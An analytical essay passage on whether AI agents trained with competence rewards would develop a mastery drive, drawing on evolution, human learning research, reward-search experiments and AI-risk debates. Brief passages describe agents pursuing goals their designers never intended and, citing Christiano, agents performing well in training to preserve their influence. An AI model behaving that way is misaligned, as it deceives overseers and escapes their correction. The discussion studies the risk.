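The main experiment used a 6-by-6 grid divided by barriers into four rooms. Each world had boxes in two of its four corners, giving six possible arrangements. A closed box contained food. When the agent opened it, the box stood half-open for one step, and the agent had to eat at once or the food escaped. The box then stayed open, with a one-in-ten chance of closing at each step. Each meal added one to the agent's fitness and satisfied its hunger for one step.

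Singh and colleagues tested about 54,000 reward functions. Each assigned a number to every combination of hunger and the state of the two boxes, ignoring the agent's position. For each function, they simulated many lives of a Q-learning agent and averaged the number of meals. In one version of the experiment, a life lasted 10,000 steps and closed boxes held food throughout. In the other, a life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000. This first half was a crude version of childhood, during which nothing the agent did could raise its fitness.

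These were the best rewards that the search found:

| State of the agent and boxes | Food throughout | Food only in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
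| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

When food is available throughout, the agent receives a positive reward for opening a box even if it then fails to eat. When there is no food for the first 10,000 steps, opening a box carries a small penalty, but a smaller one than any other hungry state. The reward for opening a box is only 0.04 higher than for an ordinary hungry step, compared with 0.35 or 0.55 higher for eating, but that is enough to make the agent seek out boxes. It therefore learns where the boxes are and how to reach them before food appears, and then begins eating at close to its full rate.

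An agent whose reward depended only on whether it had just eaten had to learn after step 10,000 that opening boxes led to food. It also tended to wait beside one box for it to close. The agent with the best reward ran back and forth between the two boxes, and it got more food because walking to the other box usually took less time than waiting for the first to close.

The empty childhood shows how a drive could persist when it no longer serves its function. The second column's reward for opening a box doesn't depend on there being food inside. In a world where the boxes were always empty, opening them would still be the most rewarding thing this agent could do, and it would go on opening them indefinitely. But the same experiment shows why selection would limit such a drive. Agents with some of the other reward functions kept both boxes open even more often than agents with the best one,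 but they didn't take the time to eat after opening a box, so they had lower fitness.

A second experiment produced a larger gap. A simulated bird lived on a small grid of three corridors, with a worm hidden at the end of one of them. When it ate the worm, another appeared in a different corridor, and the bird could see a worm only when standing on it. Singh and colleagues let the reward combine two features, eating and doing something the bird had not done recently:

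$$r(s,a) = \beta_F\,\phi_F(s) + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

$\phi_F$ is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, $c$ is the number of steps since it last took this action in this place, and the two $\beta$s are the weights being searched for. Repeating an action at once earns nothing from the second term, while taking one left for ten steps earns 0.9 times that term's weight. The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for taking a neglected action. Over 10,000 steps, birds with this reward ate about 409 worms on average. Birds that moved at random ate about 61, and birds rewarded only for eating ate about one.

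Birds rewarded only for eating did so badly because they planned as if they could currently see everything relevant, so they kept expecting worms where they had found them before. Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to make up for an agent's limitations, such as a short life or a poor model of the world. They quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argued that a creature that understood the world perfectly would do best by simply wanting as many descendants as possible. On this view, animals enjoy exploration partly because they are bad at working out when exploring will help them.

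These experiments support a primary reward for exploring or handling things more than one for competence. The agent gets the same reward for a half-open box on its first clumsy success as on its thousandth. None of the 54,000 candidate rewards could have rewarded improvement, because none included a record of the agent's skill. The reward that emerged resembles the "manipulation drive" that Harlow attributed to his monkeys more than White's broad urge towards competence. The researchers also chose which features a reward could depend on, and they set the boxes' closing rate so that running between them would benefit the agent.

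### A means that becomes an end

*The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (Allport, 1937) is the best-known statement of the second history. Allport argued against theories that traced every adult motive to a few inborn ones. In William McDougall's psychology, for instance, only instincts could move people to act, so a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac drew its energy from the parental instinct. Allport thought adult motives were far too varied to be explained this way. He proposed that a motive may grow out of an earlier one and then become independent of it, so that the remaining connection between them "is historical, not functional". He called this functional autonomy.

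His examples include a musician who first masters an instrument because somebody has sneered at their playing. Years later nobody sneers, and the musician loves the instrument more than anything else. A student takes a course because it is compulsory or meets at a convenient hour, and becomes absorbed in the subject for life. (The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre has a similar example, of a child who learns chess for sweets.)

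Workmanship is the case closest to mastery. A good workman feels compelled to do a clean job even when neither his income nor anyone's praise depends on it. When shoddy building is common, his standards may cost him money, but he still cannot do careless work. The economist Thorstein Veblen had called workmanship an instinct. Allport replied that it was an acquired habit with so firm a hold that Veblen had mistaken it for an instinct.

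Allport also collected experiments, but many of them show only that behaviour can persist. Rats that had learned a habit when hungry often performed it when full. Others kept using a long route to a goal for a while after learning a shorter one. Rats whose ears had been painted with an irritant were still scratching more than usual a month later, when a microscope showed no remaining irritation. Allport also cites a mollusc that kept burrowing and surfacing with the tides for several days after its removal to a laboratory. The animals could have done all this without wanting anything new. Factory workers offer a closer parallel. Workers who had been paid extra to speed up kept the faster pace after the extra pay stopped, though that too may have been habit.

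McDougall had already objected to an earlier version of the idea, Robert Woodworth's 1918 proposal that the "mechanisms" people develop to satisfy a drive can become drives themselves. If so, McDougall asked in 1920, why do habits and skills not become stronger motives the more perfectly we learn them? People have practised walking, speaking and dressing more than almost anything else, yet they do these things mostly as a means to other ends.

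Allport accepted that this defeated Woodworth's wording. He answered that a skill drives a person only while it is unfinished. A small child learning to dress does it for its own sake, and a new driver is eager to master the car. Once the skill becomes automatic, the person uses it only as a means to other ends. Allport connected this with experiments in which people remembered interrupted tasks better than completed ones, and returned to the interrupted tasks even against considerable opposition. On this account, people keep a lasting interest in an art, a science or a craft because they never finish mastering it.

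This explains the cellist's tenth year, provided that she still hears something wrong with her playing. It also fits the students in Molinaro and colleagues' potion game, who favoured recipes they were close to working out. But the reply makes the theory harder to test, because Allport can explain any loss of interest by saying the skill had been perfected, and any lasting interest by saying it had not. He concedes in a footnote that some people seem to enjoy walking or talking for its own sake long after learning how. His own workman is also a difficult case, since he may have laid bricks perfectly for decades. He is bound by a standard for each new job, which the pull of an unfinished skill does not obviously explain.

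The musician and the student both began for an external reason and came to love the activity, but that reason may only have introduced them to something they were always going to enjoy. A person born with a liking for getting better at things still has to take up a particular skill before they can enjoy improving at it. Someone watching the student would see the same sequence whether a means had become an end or the activity had satisfied an inborn drive.

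Allport's idea of functional autonomy, that acquired motives can become independent of their origins, weakens one part of the case for a built-in drive to explore. Exploration keeps its appeal without being paired again with a primary reward, which counts against its being an ordinary secondary reward. But an acquired taste for exploring could also keep its appeal if it had become independent of its origins. The early appearance of exploration is better evidence for a built-in drive, because infants have had little time to acquire motives.

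Both accounts can be true of one person. Natural selection cannot have built in a love of the cello, because the instrument is only a few centuries old. But Singh and colleagues point out that whatever predicts a built-in intrinsic reward can become rewarding through learning, as the sound of a tin opener can for a hungry cat. The cello might then appeal to a cellist because it has so often preceded the inborn pleasure of improving. Her attachment to the instrument would be learned but would still depend on the primary reward. It should therefore fade if playing stopped giving her that pleasure, whereas a functionally autonomous attachment would persist.

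### Rewarding effort and then withdrawing the reward

An experiment can separate these possibilities better than an anecdote can. The experimenter trains a randomly chosen group to use something to get a reward, then removes the reward and checks whether the group still seeks that thing out. Because chance decides who gets the training, an inborn liking cannot explain a difference between the trained and untrained groups.

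Psychologists have studied acquired competence motives mostly through effort. From the 1970s to the 1990s, Robert Eisenberger and his colleagues developed a theory called learned industriousness. According to *Training Willpower*, a 2022 review, an animal or person that repeatedly gets larger rewards for harder tasks comes to expect a large reward whenever it feels effort, so effort becomes a secondary reward. In the early experiments, rats and children rewarded for a hard task later worked harder and persisted longer than those rewarded for an easy one.

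Clay, Mlynski and colleagues published the most thorough test in adults in 2022, in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*. In their laboratory experiment, 121 people watched letters appear one at a time and pressed a key when a letter matched the one shown one, two or three places earlier, a task that gets much harder as the gap grows. After each of 15 blocks, participants received between 1 and 60 cents. For one group, harder blocks paid more, and within each difficulty level, pay rose with a measure of how forcefully the heart was beating, a sign of mental effort. The other group received random amounts.

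Everyone then solved 50 addition problems, choosing from five levels of difficulty. At the easiest level they added four numbers between 1 and 3, and at the hardest, four numbers between 7 and 35. They knew the task paid nothing and that they would not learn how well they had done. The switch to a new task mattered because paying people for an activity can reduce their interest in it, which could hide any new liking for effort.

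The group that had been paid for effort chose an average level of 3.10, against 2.87 for the other group. The difference was statistically significant after Clay and colleagues adjusted for how good at maths people considered themselves ($p = 0.029$), but not quite significant without that adjustment ($p = 0.055$). They then ran five online versions with 1,457 people in total, this time basing the pay on difficulty alone. Two of the five found a significant effect, and the pooled difference across all five was 0.22 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.33). With a difference of that size, a random person from the trained group would choose harder problems than a random person from the other group about 56 per cent of the time.

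About 15 minutes of payment had a small effect on unpaid choices, and the effect did not wear off over the 50 problems. But those problems took only about 20 minutes, which is too short to show whether effort had become an independent motive or was still a secondary reward that would soon fade. Clay and colleagues also cannot rule out a short-lived habit of choosing whatever had recently paid well. In the laboratory experiment, the hardest blocks paid 40 to 60 cents and the easiest 1 to 5, so participants may have learned to choose difficult tasks without coming to value effort.

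Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues (2025), in *The pleasure of effort*, removed some of this ambiguity. They paid 94 people for effort during a memory task, measuring effort by a phase of the heartbeat that shortens when a person tries harder. Each 0.2 milliseconds of shortening earned one cent. Another 100 people received the same sums in a shuffled order, so their pay did not track their effort. Both groups then solved unpaid addition problems while electrodes recorded activity in the muscle that pulls the mouth into a smile. After hard problems, this muscle was more active in the group that had been paid for effort, by about 12 per cent of its resting level. The groups did not differ before or during the problems.

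The trained group did not give higher ratings for wanting to do hard problems or for liking them either. In an exploratory analysis, Kraus and colleagues found that people in that group whose smiling muscle was more active after hard problems tended to report liking those problems more. They suggest that the pleasure came at the end because the payment had come at the end in training, so participants had learned to enjoy having made an effort more than making one. This differs from wanting to exert oneself, since a person could feel the same pleasure after finishing a task they had not wanted to do.

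Other attempts have produced weaker results. A 2024 study by Lin and colleagues found limited evidence that rewarding effort made people choose harder tasks once the rewards had stopped, and mixed evidence that the preference carried over to an unrelated task. Brooker and Lo Iacono (2025), in *A Comment on "An Experimental Manipulation of the Value of Effort"*, reanalysed the data and got the same results, so a statistical error does not explain the weak findings. Researchers had also reported a related effect in pigeons, which seemed to prefer a signal they had worked harder to obtain. But an abstract reproduced by Behaviorist Book Club describes six failed attempts to repeat this, in which birds had to peck once for one signal and 20 or 40 times for another.

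In *An 8-week jump training did not boost effort value* (2026), eight weeks of strenuous exercise did not reliably change how much students valued physical effort or how much of it they volunteered on a different task. Nobody paid the students in proportion to their exertion, which weakens the study as a test of Eisenberger's theory. But the result does count against the idea that practice is enough to make people like effort.

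The short experiments may also not create a new motive at all. *Breaking Procrastination Down* (2026) found that reinforcement during a task made effort feel more rewarding, although participants did not report putting in more effort. The paper interprets this as a single session reviving associations between effort and reward that people formed long before. If the same is true of Clay and colleagues' participants, their 15 minutes of payment revived associations formed over 20 years of parents and teachers rewarding hard work, and a learner without that history might have shown no effect.

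Winkielman and Jasko (2026), in *The Value of Effort in Actions and Thoughts*, propose instead that people value effort to the extent that it helps them towards their goals and is proportionate to those goals. On their view, someone who chooses the harder sums may still be treating effort as a means, perhaps to feeling capable or to making good use of an hour in a laboratory. The lack of payment does not rule this out, since a person might want things other than money.

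All of this evidence concerns effort rather than competence, and the two differ because a person can try hard without improving and an expert can perform very well with little effort. Clay and colleagues argue that ordinary life often teaches people to avoid effort. Schools and employers mostly reward success, and people fail most often at the tasks that demand the most effort, so they come to see effort as a sign that they may fail. This is another reason a learner rewarded only for success might come to prefer easy tasks.

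### Which history a machine would repeat

Suppose the designers of the robot arm build the competence reward into its critic, so that the arm is rewarded when its failure rate falls. This resembles the first history, because a process outside the learner has made improvement rewarding to serve some further purpose. Evidence that human infants are born with such a reward, and that a simulated search can favour something similar, is relevant to this arm.

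The evolution of a built-in mastery drive does not show an instrumental goal becoming an intrinsic one, because that requires an agent that first pursues something as a means. Natural selection had no goals, and our ancestors did not begin exploring in order to leave more descendants and later come to value exploration for its own sake. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) illustrates the difference with a simulated agent that gained fitness only by eating but could not eat when thirsty. Every reward function that outperformed the best purely food-based one included a penalty for thirst. The researchers could see drinking as a means to fitness, but these reward functions made relief from thirst rewarding from the agent's first step, so none of the agent's goals changed from instrumental to intrinsic.

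Now suppose the critic rewards the arm only for opening latches. The arm learns that practising on spare latches makes it better at opening the ones that earn reward, so it starts to practise. If it kept practising after opening latches was no longer one of its goals, an instrumental goal would have become intrinsic. Allport's musician and workman are supposed to illustrate this change, and the experiments on learned industriousness come closest to a controlled test of it. Infants' early exploration has no bearing on whether it happens. The disappointing results for learned industriousness, in turn, give no reason to expect that a competence reward written in by the designers would fail to produce a drive.

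The two routes also differ in how many systems they could affect. The first concerns only agents whose designers chose to reward competence. The second, if it works in machines, could affect almost any trained agent, because skill reliably comes before reward in nearly every task. The second is therefore the more worrying precedent for anyone who wants to avoid unintended goals. However, its best experimental support in people is a small shift in the difficulty of the sums they choose, measured within an hour of the last payment. If Allport's reply to McDougall is right, a motive acquired this way would also lose its force once the arm could open every latch without fail, and would last only in work that is never finished, such as scientific research.

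## Natural selection compared with designers who choose an objective

According to step 3 of the inference, training an agent with competence rewards is relevantly similar to the process that gave people their mastery drive. That process had two levels, natural selection and learning within a lifetime. The comparison's predictions depend on which level training is supposed to resemble.

Under natural selection, gene variants that make their carriers more likely to leave offspring become common over many generations. Genes guide the building of a brain, including its learning rules and the circuitry that makes some experiences rewarding and others painful. Specific desires form over a lifetime, as a person's experiences and the rewards that come with them alter the connections in that brain, so no gene contains a desire such as a love of the cello. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*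 describes a matching division inside the brain, drawn from the work of the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. A learning subsystem starts out rather like an untrained neural network, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem supplies the goals and reward signals that shape what it learns.

Gradient training directly adjusts the network's weights, which encode whatever habits or desires the robot arm has. If one way of gripping the latch tends to earn reward, training makes the arm more likely to use it. Natural selection influenced an ancestor's grip only indirectly, by favouring genes whose carriers were more likely to learn good grips for themselves, for instance because they enjoyed handling things.

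### Pope's case for looking at human learning

Writers on AI risk have often compared training with natural selection, as Yudkowsky and Soares do in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Evolution selected people for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well an individual's genes spread, counting the copies that relatives carry. Because people nevertheless use condoms, these writers argue that training an agent on an objective does not guarantee that the agent will want that objective.

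Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks this comparison uses the wrong level. Let $D$ stand for a person's desires, $L$ for the brain's learning rules, $r$ for its reward circuitry, $E$ for the environment the person grows up in, and $S$ for the whole history of selection. Pope's starting point is then

$$P(D \mid L, r, E, S) = P(D \mid L, r, E).$$

Natural selection strongly influenced a person's learning rule $L$ and reward $r$. But if we already know $L$, $r$ and the person's upbringing, knowing how selection produced $L$ and $r$ doesn't help us predict the person's desires. Pope compares artificial agents with human learners because both have a learning rule, a reward and an environment.

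Human learning and gradient training both directly adjust a very large number of connections in the system that does the thinking, whereas evolution changes the genome, which is small even beside current neural networks. There is also more evidence about learning, because billions of people, with slightly different brains and upbringings, have each developed desires from a system of rewards, whereas the species evolved once. Researchers can watch people learn and run experiments on them, but they can only guess at the pressures on early humans and still do not know which of them produced general intelligence. Pope estimated that roughly 60 per cent of the evidence on how trained agents' values form should come from human learning and 4 per cent from human evolution, with the rest from fields such as economics and machine learning. Pope later shifted much of the weight to results from machine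 learning.

On this view, people's values resemble what they found rewarding as they grew up. Someone who grew up loving dogs is unlikely to want a future without dogs. But people don't necessarily want the reward itself. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them unlimited pleasure and killed a family member.

Pope also objects that people never had the chance to value genetic fitness, because our ancestors had no concept of it. If reward strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, it cannot strengthen a thought that nobody has. Selection couldn't have supplied the value either, because it works on differences between individuals, and no early human cared about fitness as such more than any other did. Food and pain are easier to attach a value to because learners experience them constantly and form concepts of them early.

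People can notice their own competence, as they can notice food and pain, without knowing anything about heredity. A toolmaker could tell that she was striking better flakes than she had last winter. People's indifference to genetic fitness is therefore a poor reason to doubt that an agent rewarded for competence could come to want competence.

A particular agent might still be unable to form the concept of improvement. The robot arm's critic keeps a record of the last hundred attempts, but suppose the network itself receives only a camera image and the arm's joint angles. The network then cannot tell whether it is improving, and could not come to want improvement however long the critic rewarded it. A language model trained to control the arm could form the concept, because its training text would have contained many references to getting better at things.

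### Competence as the objective or as a by-product

Natural selection favoured reproduction, and people came to want many other things, including mastery of skills such as playing the cello. If a designer's competence reward takes the place of reproductive success in this comparison, it implies that the agent will want things that happened to accompany competence during training, such as the rattle of a latch. The agent would care about competence itself as little as most people care about genetic fitness.

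Now suppose the competence reward corresponds to the brain's reward circuitry. If that circuitry does reward competence, people who love mastery are a precedent for wanting what one's reward signal tracks. This is the reading that supports step 4, but it makes natural selection irrelevant to the argument, except as an explanation of where the circuitry came from.

The usual version of the inference seems to switch between these readings. Step 1 treats competence as a means to what selection favoured, while step 3 treats it as what the training process rewards. Support for the inference has to come from what happens to a learner after it is rewarded, even though the evolved human mastery drive makes the inference sound well supported.

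### Engineers in evolution's place

Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, also rejects the comparison with evolution, arguing that people will do most of the design work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as versatile as a human mind. He defines the comparison in three parts. People run an automated search, such as gradient descent, to find an inner algorithm. The search does the real design work, so even the people who started it don't understand the basic principles of the result. The inner algorithm is intelligent by itself, without the search continuing to run. Byrnes argues that AGI will not fit all three parts, although human brains do: evolution designed them from scratch, and people can answer hard questions without waiting for their descendants to evolve.

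Part of the case is historical. Engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied birds and aerodynamics, rather than generating random machines and keeping the ones that flew a little better over many generations. People also invented the well-known learning algorithms. Byrnes adds that automated search suits programs that take little computing power to run but are too complicated for anyone to write by hand, like one that recognises trucks in photographs. A single run of a learning algorithm, by contrast, may occupy a supercomputer for weeks, so trying millions of variants would take an enormous amount of computing, and its principles are simple enough for people to work out.

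Byrnes would rather compare the genome with computer code:

| In a person | In a trained agent |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code for training and running the agent |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training |
| How the adult thinks and acts | The trained agent |

Evolution is missing from the table because the engineers who write the code take its place. This changes where a reward for competence could come from. In the box experiment, an outer search found a reward for opening boxes that no one had written. Engineers who write the reward by hand will reward competence only if they see a use for it. Byrnes expects them to start with whatever reward is easy and obvious, then proceed by trial and error. This doesn't guarantee a good outcome, and Byrnes says he has no idea whether it makes a safe system easier or harder to build.

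Byrnes's argument leaves a gap that has become more important since 2021. People wrote the algorithm that trains a language model, but gradient training produced the procedure the model uses to pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Byrnes discussed this ability in GPT-3 and did not think it was the right kind of learning for AGI. Charlie Steiner, commenting on *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, suggests that if future systems do a lot of meta-learning (learning how to learn), evolution may be a better comparison than human learning.

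An agent that keeps learning while it works on a long task would learn at two levels. Its weights would correspond roughly to genes, and what it picks up during the task would correspond to learning within a lifetime. If agents that practised early in the task did better later, training that rewarded only success at the end might produce a taste for practice. The designers would not have specified that taste and might not know it was there.

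### What survives of the evolution argument

The most general objection in *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, which peralice posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2026, is that a broad analogy stops being useful once there is direct evidence. Knowing that most wars have fewer than a million casualties might help someone make a guess about the next war, but for the war in Ukraine, even poor reports are better evidence than an average over other wars. Researchers can now train models and observe how they behave in unfamiliar situations, so peralice thinks that comparisons with evolution have lost whatever value they had in 2005.

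The post also objects that selection produces a type of organism, while a training run produces one particular agent. It may be impossible to write a genome that makes every adult want some highly abstract thing, whatever their upbringing, so we learn little from evolution's failure to do so. The equivalent for an AI would be to give it a goal by choosing only the network's architecture and the training settings, which nobody is trying to do.

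In peralice's view, people have not strayed so far from what selection favours. Selection spreads heritable traits, and DNA is only the material that stores them. Most animals could make spare copies of their DNA in every cell with few extra resources, but this would not raise their fitness. Most people want there to be future people much like themselves, which comes close to wanting their traits to spread. Drives with no obvious link to reproduction may also have helped to build industrial civilisation, and the human population grew rapidly along with it.

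This last point bears on step 2 because an urge to perfect skills is a good candidate for such a drive. If the love of skill helped to produce better ploughs and vaccines, the drive as a whole may still be serving its function, regardless of how the cellist spends her evenings. One commenter replied that nobody could measure such an effect, but anyone can count births, and people have far more children than chance would produce and far fewer than they could. The author agreed that the population argument was the most speculative part of the post.

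Even so, *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts the argument's weakest form, that a process that selects things by some criterion can produce things whose goals differ from it. This claim does not depend on evolution. A participant in the discussion under *Natural selection vs gradient descent* makes it about reinforcement learning alone, saying that a model trained on a reward function need not have the explicit goal of maximising that reward, or even know what it is. Paul Christiano (2022) also accepts the claim in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, although much of that essay criticises Yudkowsky. Christiano adds that, past some level of ability, agents with very different motives would all perform well in training, since doing so is a way to preserve their influence over the world.

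This weak claim doesn't support the prediction that a competence reward will produce a love of competence. It is equally consistent with an agent that loves skill although its designers rewarded something else, and with one that cares about something else although its designers rewarded skill. The evolution of human drives gives no reason to expect one of these over the other.

### A designer with foresight

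Unlike natural selection, engineers have some foresight. A commenter in an online argument about the analogy devised a thought experiment to show that this may not be enough to achieve a designer's objective. In it, a demigod called Ev designs human beings on the African savannah 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. Ev gives them a powerful learning algorithm and works out sensible drives for them. They dislike injury, enjoy sweet food when hungry, and feel an urge to explore their surroundings. Ev tests them on the savannah, adjusts a few settings, and then leaves them alone until the present day.

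Ev would find much of modern life strange. People eat ice cream and refuse to walk under ladders. Some take drugs to suppress the appetite Ev gave them, and others satisfy the urge to explore by wandering through video games without leaving the house. Each drive made sense for the conditions Ev had in mind, and the surprises come mainly from the world people later built.

A competence drive fits the thought experiment easily. Ev, the imagined designer, would have added the drive so that people learned to hunt and make tools, but it now also leads some of them to solve Rubik's cubes. The thought experiment also avoids several objections to comparisons with evolution, because Ev has a purpose, writes the reward function directly and leaves the rest to learning within a lifetime.

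But engineers can go back and check their work, which Ev never does. If they saw the robot arm opening latches for no reason, they could penalise that in further training. This works only for desires that the engineers can detect, and only while they are still training the arm. The commenter who invented Ev expects that some AI systems will eventually act on their own for long periods, inventing new technology without people knowing or approving the details. Their designers would then have roughly as much control as Ev had after leaving the savannah.

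### Breeding dogs

Animal breeders also have a purpose, but they must pursue it through selection because they cannot write a reward function. Christiano considers breeding a better comparison than natural selection because people deliberately shape training, and he thinks it leads to a much more tentative conclusion. He expects that humans bred for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both, at least across the range of behaviour that people show now. If careful breeders stayed in charge throughout, the process might not fail until abilities were far beyond today's.

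*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* uses dogs as its example. Breeders choose both the animals' surroundings and which animals reproduce, much as AI developers choose training tasks and rewards. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and seeing a human face triggers a strong release of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. The essay's prediction about superintelligent dogs is less certain. Such dogs might fill the world with ideal owners and have no further use for their existing ones.

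Training a neural network is more like human learning than breeding in two respects. Gradient descent adjusts every weight on every example, whereas breeders have to wait for a useful variant to appear. A large network can also learn an idea as complex as good companionship, which a dog's genome cannot encode, and developers can try to connect that idea to the network's behaviour. However, developers and breeders can both choose what to reward, while nobody chooses what a human brain finds rewarding, and a child's brain may reward cruelty or cheating. For this reason, *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* keeps both comparisons.

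Breeding also has unplanned results. Breeding pugs for flat faces made it hard for them to breathe. But a breeder starts with an animal whose basic traits are known and can change it only a little at a time, whereas a network starts from random weights and so may have many more ways to acquire traits that nobody was checking for.

Sheepdogs probably come closest to having been bred for competence. Shepherds kept the collies that were good at controlling sheep, and some of those collies' descendants now try to round up children or ducks, so the drive clearly extends beyond its original function. But it is a drive to stalk and circle moving things, and there is little sign that collies care how well they herd. In the terms used for Harlow's monkeys, selection for skill seems to have produced a liking for the activity, which is weaker evidence than the inference requires.

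### When a drive outruns a designer's purpose

Designers have purposes, unlike natural selection, and what it would mean for an agent's drive to extend beyond its function depends on those purposes.

Designers may want competence. The robot arm's makers reward a falling failure rate because they need an arm that opens latches reliably. If the arm ends up wanting to improve, that drive serves their purpose as long as they have a use for more skill, even if the arm values skill for its own sake. The drive becomes excessive once the drawbacks of further practice outweigh the benefits to the makers, as when an arm that has not failed for a year still wears out its motors on practice latches every night. Makers who wanted unlimited skill could never find the drive excessive, but they could still find that it was aimed at the wrong kind of competence, for example if the arm wanted progress and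 neglected the latches it had already mastered.

Engineers may also add a competence reward only as a training aid. The arm might fail to open a difficult latch for days, and since the critic rewards only opening it, the arm would have nothing to learn from. A bonus for mastering smaller movements lets it learn in the meantime. Once the arm can open the latch, the bonus has served its purpose, and any remaining drive to practice no longer has a function, even if it does no harm. People's mastery drive looks most like this case, because competence was useful to our ancestors as a means to something else.

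A training aid can stop helping much sooner than that, while training is still going on. Isegoria's *Thoughtful curiosity builds knowledge, and knowledge builds thoughtful curiosity* describes two video games in which agents were rewarded for meeting things they could not predict. In one, the agent learned to avoid fireballs and pits because dying always led to the same dull sequence, so curiosity produced useful behavior that the designers had not specified. In the other, a game like Pac-Man, ghosts that moved at random were unpredictable enough to distract the agent from playing, which is another case of the noisy-TV problem. The reward could stop serving its purpose in this way without the agent acquiring any lasting desire.

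Finally, the designers may want competence only as a way of getting latches open. They reward only opened latches, but the arm develops a drive to practise for its own sake. Strictly speaking, this drive is a by-product with no function to go beyond, since nobody put it there for a purpose. The designers' problem is that it exists at all. Someone could reply that training reinforced practice because practice led to opened latches, and that this effect is its function in the evolutionary sense. The drive would then go beyond its function whenever the arm's practice didn't lead to more opened latches. On that reading, this case resembles natural selection more closely than the other two do, because a process without foresight kept something that worked.

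Unlike evolution, an engineer who discovers an unwanted drive can reduce the bonus that encourages it as training goes on, or penalise idle practice in a later round of training. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether such changes remove the desire or only stop the agent from acting on it.

### Play and the need to relearn

Arguments for an artificial mastery drive often assume that a machine faces the same problem that play solves for an animal. *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, by the essayist Gwern, argues that it usually does not, and compares a kitten with a robot cat. A kitten that trips as it pounces comes to no harm, whereas an adult cat that hunted so badly would starve. The kitten has to learn for itself because the genome has no room for everything its mother has learned. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), describes the same bottleneck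 for animals in general. The animals in each generation together perform billions of steps of learning, and the results are lost when they die.

A robot cat that started with its predecessor's weights would still have to adjust to its own body, since no two sets of motors are identical, but networks can learn to do this quickly. Developers vary the simulated body a little in every training run, so the network learns to adapt while moving. According to Gwern, a robot hand and some football-playing robots trained this way coped with real hardware after a few seconds. A fleet of robot cats could also pool their experience, so that each learned from the others' mistakes.

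Gwern likewise argues that curiosity is worthwhile only in surroundings that are neither fully predictable nor chaotic, and only for a creature that can remember what it finds, act on it and live long enough for the benefit to exceed the effort. Plants, which can't act on discoveries, show no curiosity. Young animals, with more of their lives ahead of them, are more curious than old ones. A fleet of robots might not need curious members. Each robot could look fanatical, following one guess about the world until it succeeded or was destroyed, while the others learned from the result.

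The relearning explanation works better for kittens than for the cellist. It explains why she had to practise at all, since nobody could copy a great player's skill into her brain. It explains less well why she is still practising the suite in her tenth year of working on it, when she has long since learned what she needed. A general liking for improvement that selection favoured in childhood might persist in adults, but the explanation does not predict that it would persist so strongly.

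Copying also preserves only what some agent has already learned. It can't supply the first robot cat's skill or the answers to original research, because no earlier agent has learned them. Agents doing these tasks have to explore even if they feel no urge to. The commenter on *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* who expects curiosity drives by default argues similarly that a superintelligent agent might be able to plan all its exploration deliberately, but it first has to become that capable.

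A network's weights can carry a desire as well as a skill. If a competence reward left the first robot cat with a love of practice, every copy would start with that love, including copies that had nothing left to learn. Most animals play less at about the age when play stops being worth the energy, but a copied network keeps its desires unless someone trains them away.

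## Lifelong reward in people compared with gradient training

Comparing a network's training with one person's learning, as Pope recommends, avoids most of the objections to comparing it with natural selection. But reward acts on brains and networks differently, and for a network it usually stops when training ends.

### Dopamine and prediction errors

In animals the best candidate for a teaching signal is dopamine, a chemical that certain cells in the midbrain release. The standard theory holds that the brain keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the discounted reward to expect from each state $s$. When the animal moves to a new state $s'$ and receives reward $r$, the brain computes a prediction error and uses it to correct the estimate:

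$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\delta$$

Suppose a monkey hears a tone and shortly afterwards gets juice worth 1, with no discounting. At first the tone predicts nothing, so the juice produces a prediction error of 1. After many pairings the tone has a value of 1, and the juice produces no error because the monkey fully expects it. The tone now produces an error of 1, because it arrives without warning and raises the reward the monkey expects. If the juice then doesn't come, the error is −1.

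Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported this pattern in macaques in 1997 (recounted in Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*). Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons in those experiments showed it. Later work tested whether the signal causes learning. A rat that already expects food after one cue normally learns nothing about a second cue presented alongside it, because the food is not a surprise. When experimenters stimulated rats' dopamine neurons in this situation, the rats did learn about the second cue.

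The theory does not explain all dopamine activity. Many dopamine neurons do not signal prediction errors, and in one brain region dopamine climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which the basic equation rules out. Some researchers think the climb reflects motivation in the moment and has little to do with learning. *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations* (Cone, Clopath and Shouval, 2024) proposes a different model because several of the standard theory's predictions conflict with experiments.

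Suppose a cellist gets a difficult shift right half the time and expects that rate. Practice raises her success rate to 0.8 before her expectations catch up, so her prediction error averages 0.3 per attempt. It falls to zero once she expects 0.8. If the theory is roughly right, a brain that rewarded only success would produce a signal that is positive while she improves and disappears when she stops improving. If people enjoy positive prediction errors, their taste for progress might not require a separate reward for competence.

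### Where reward enters a policy gradient

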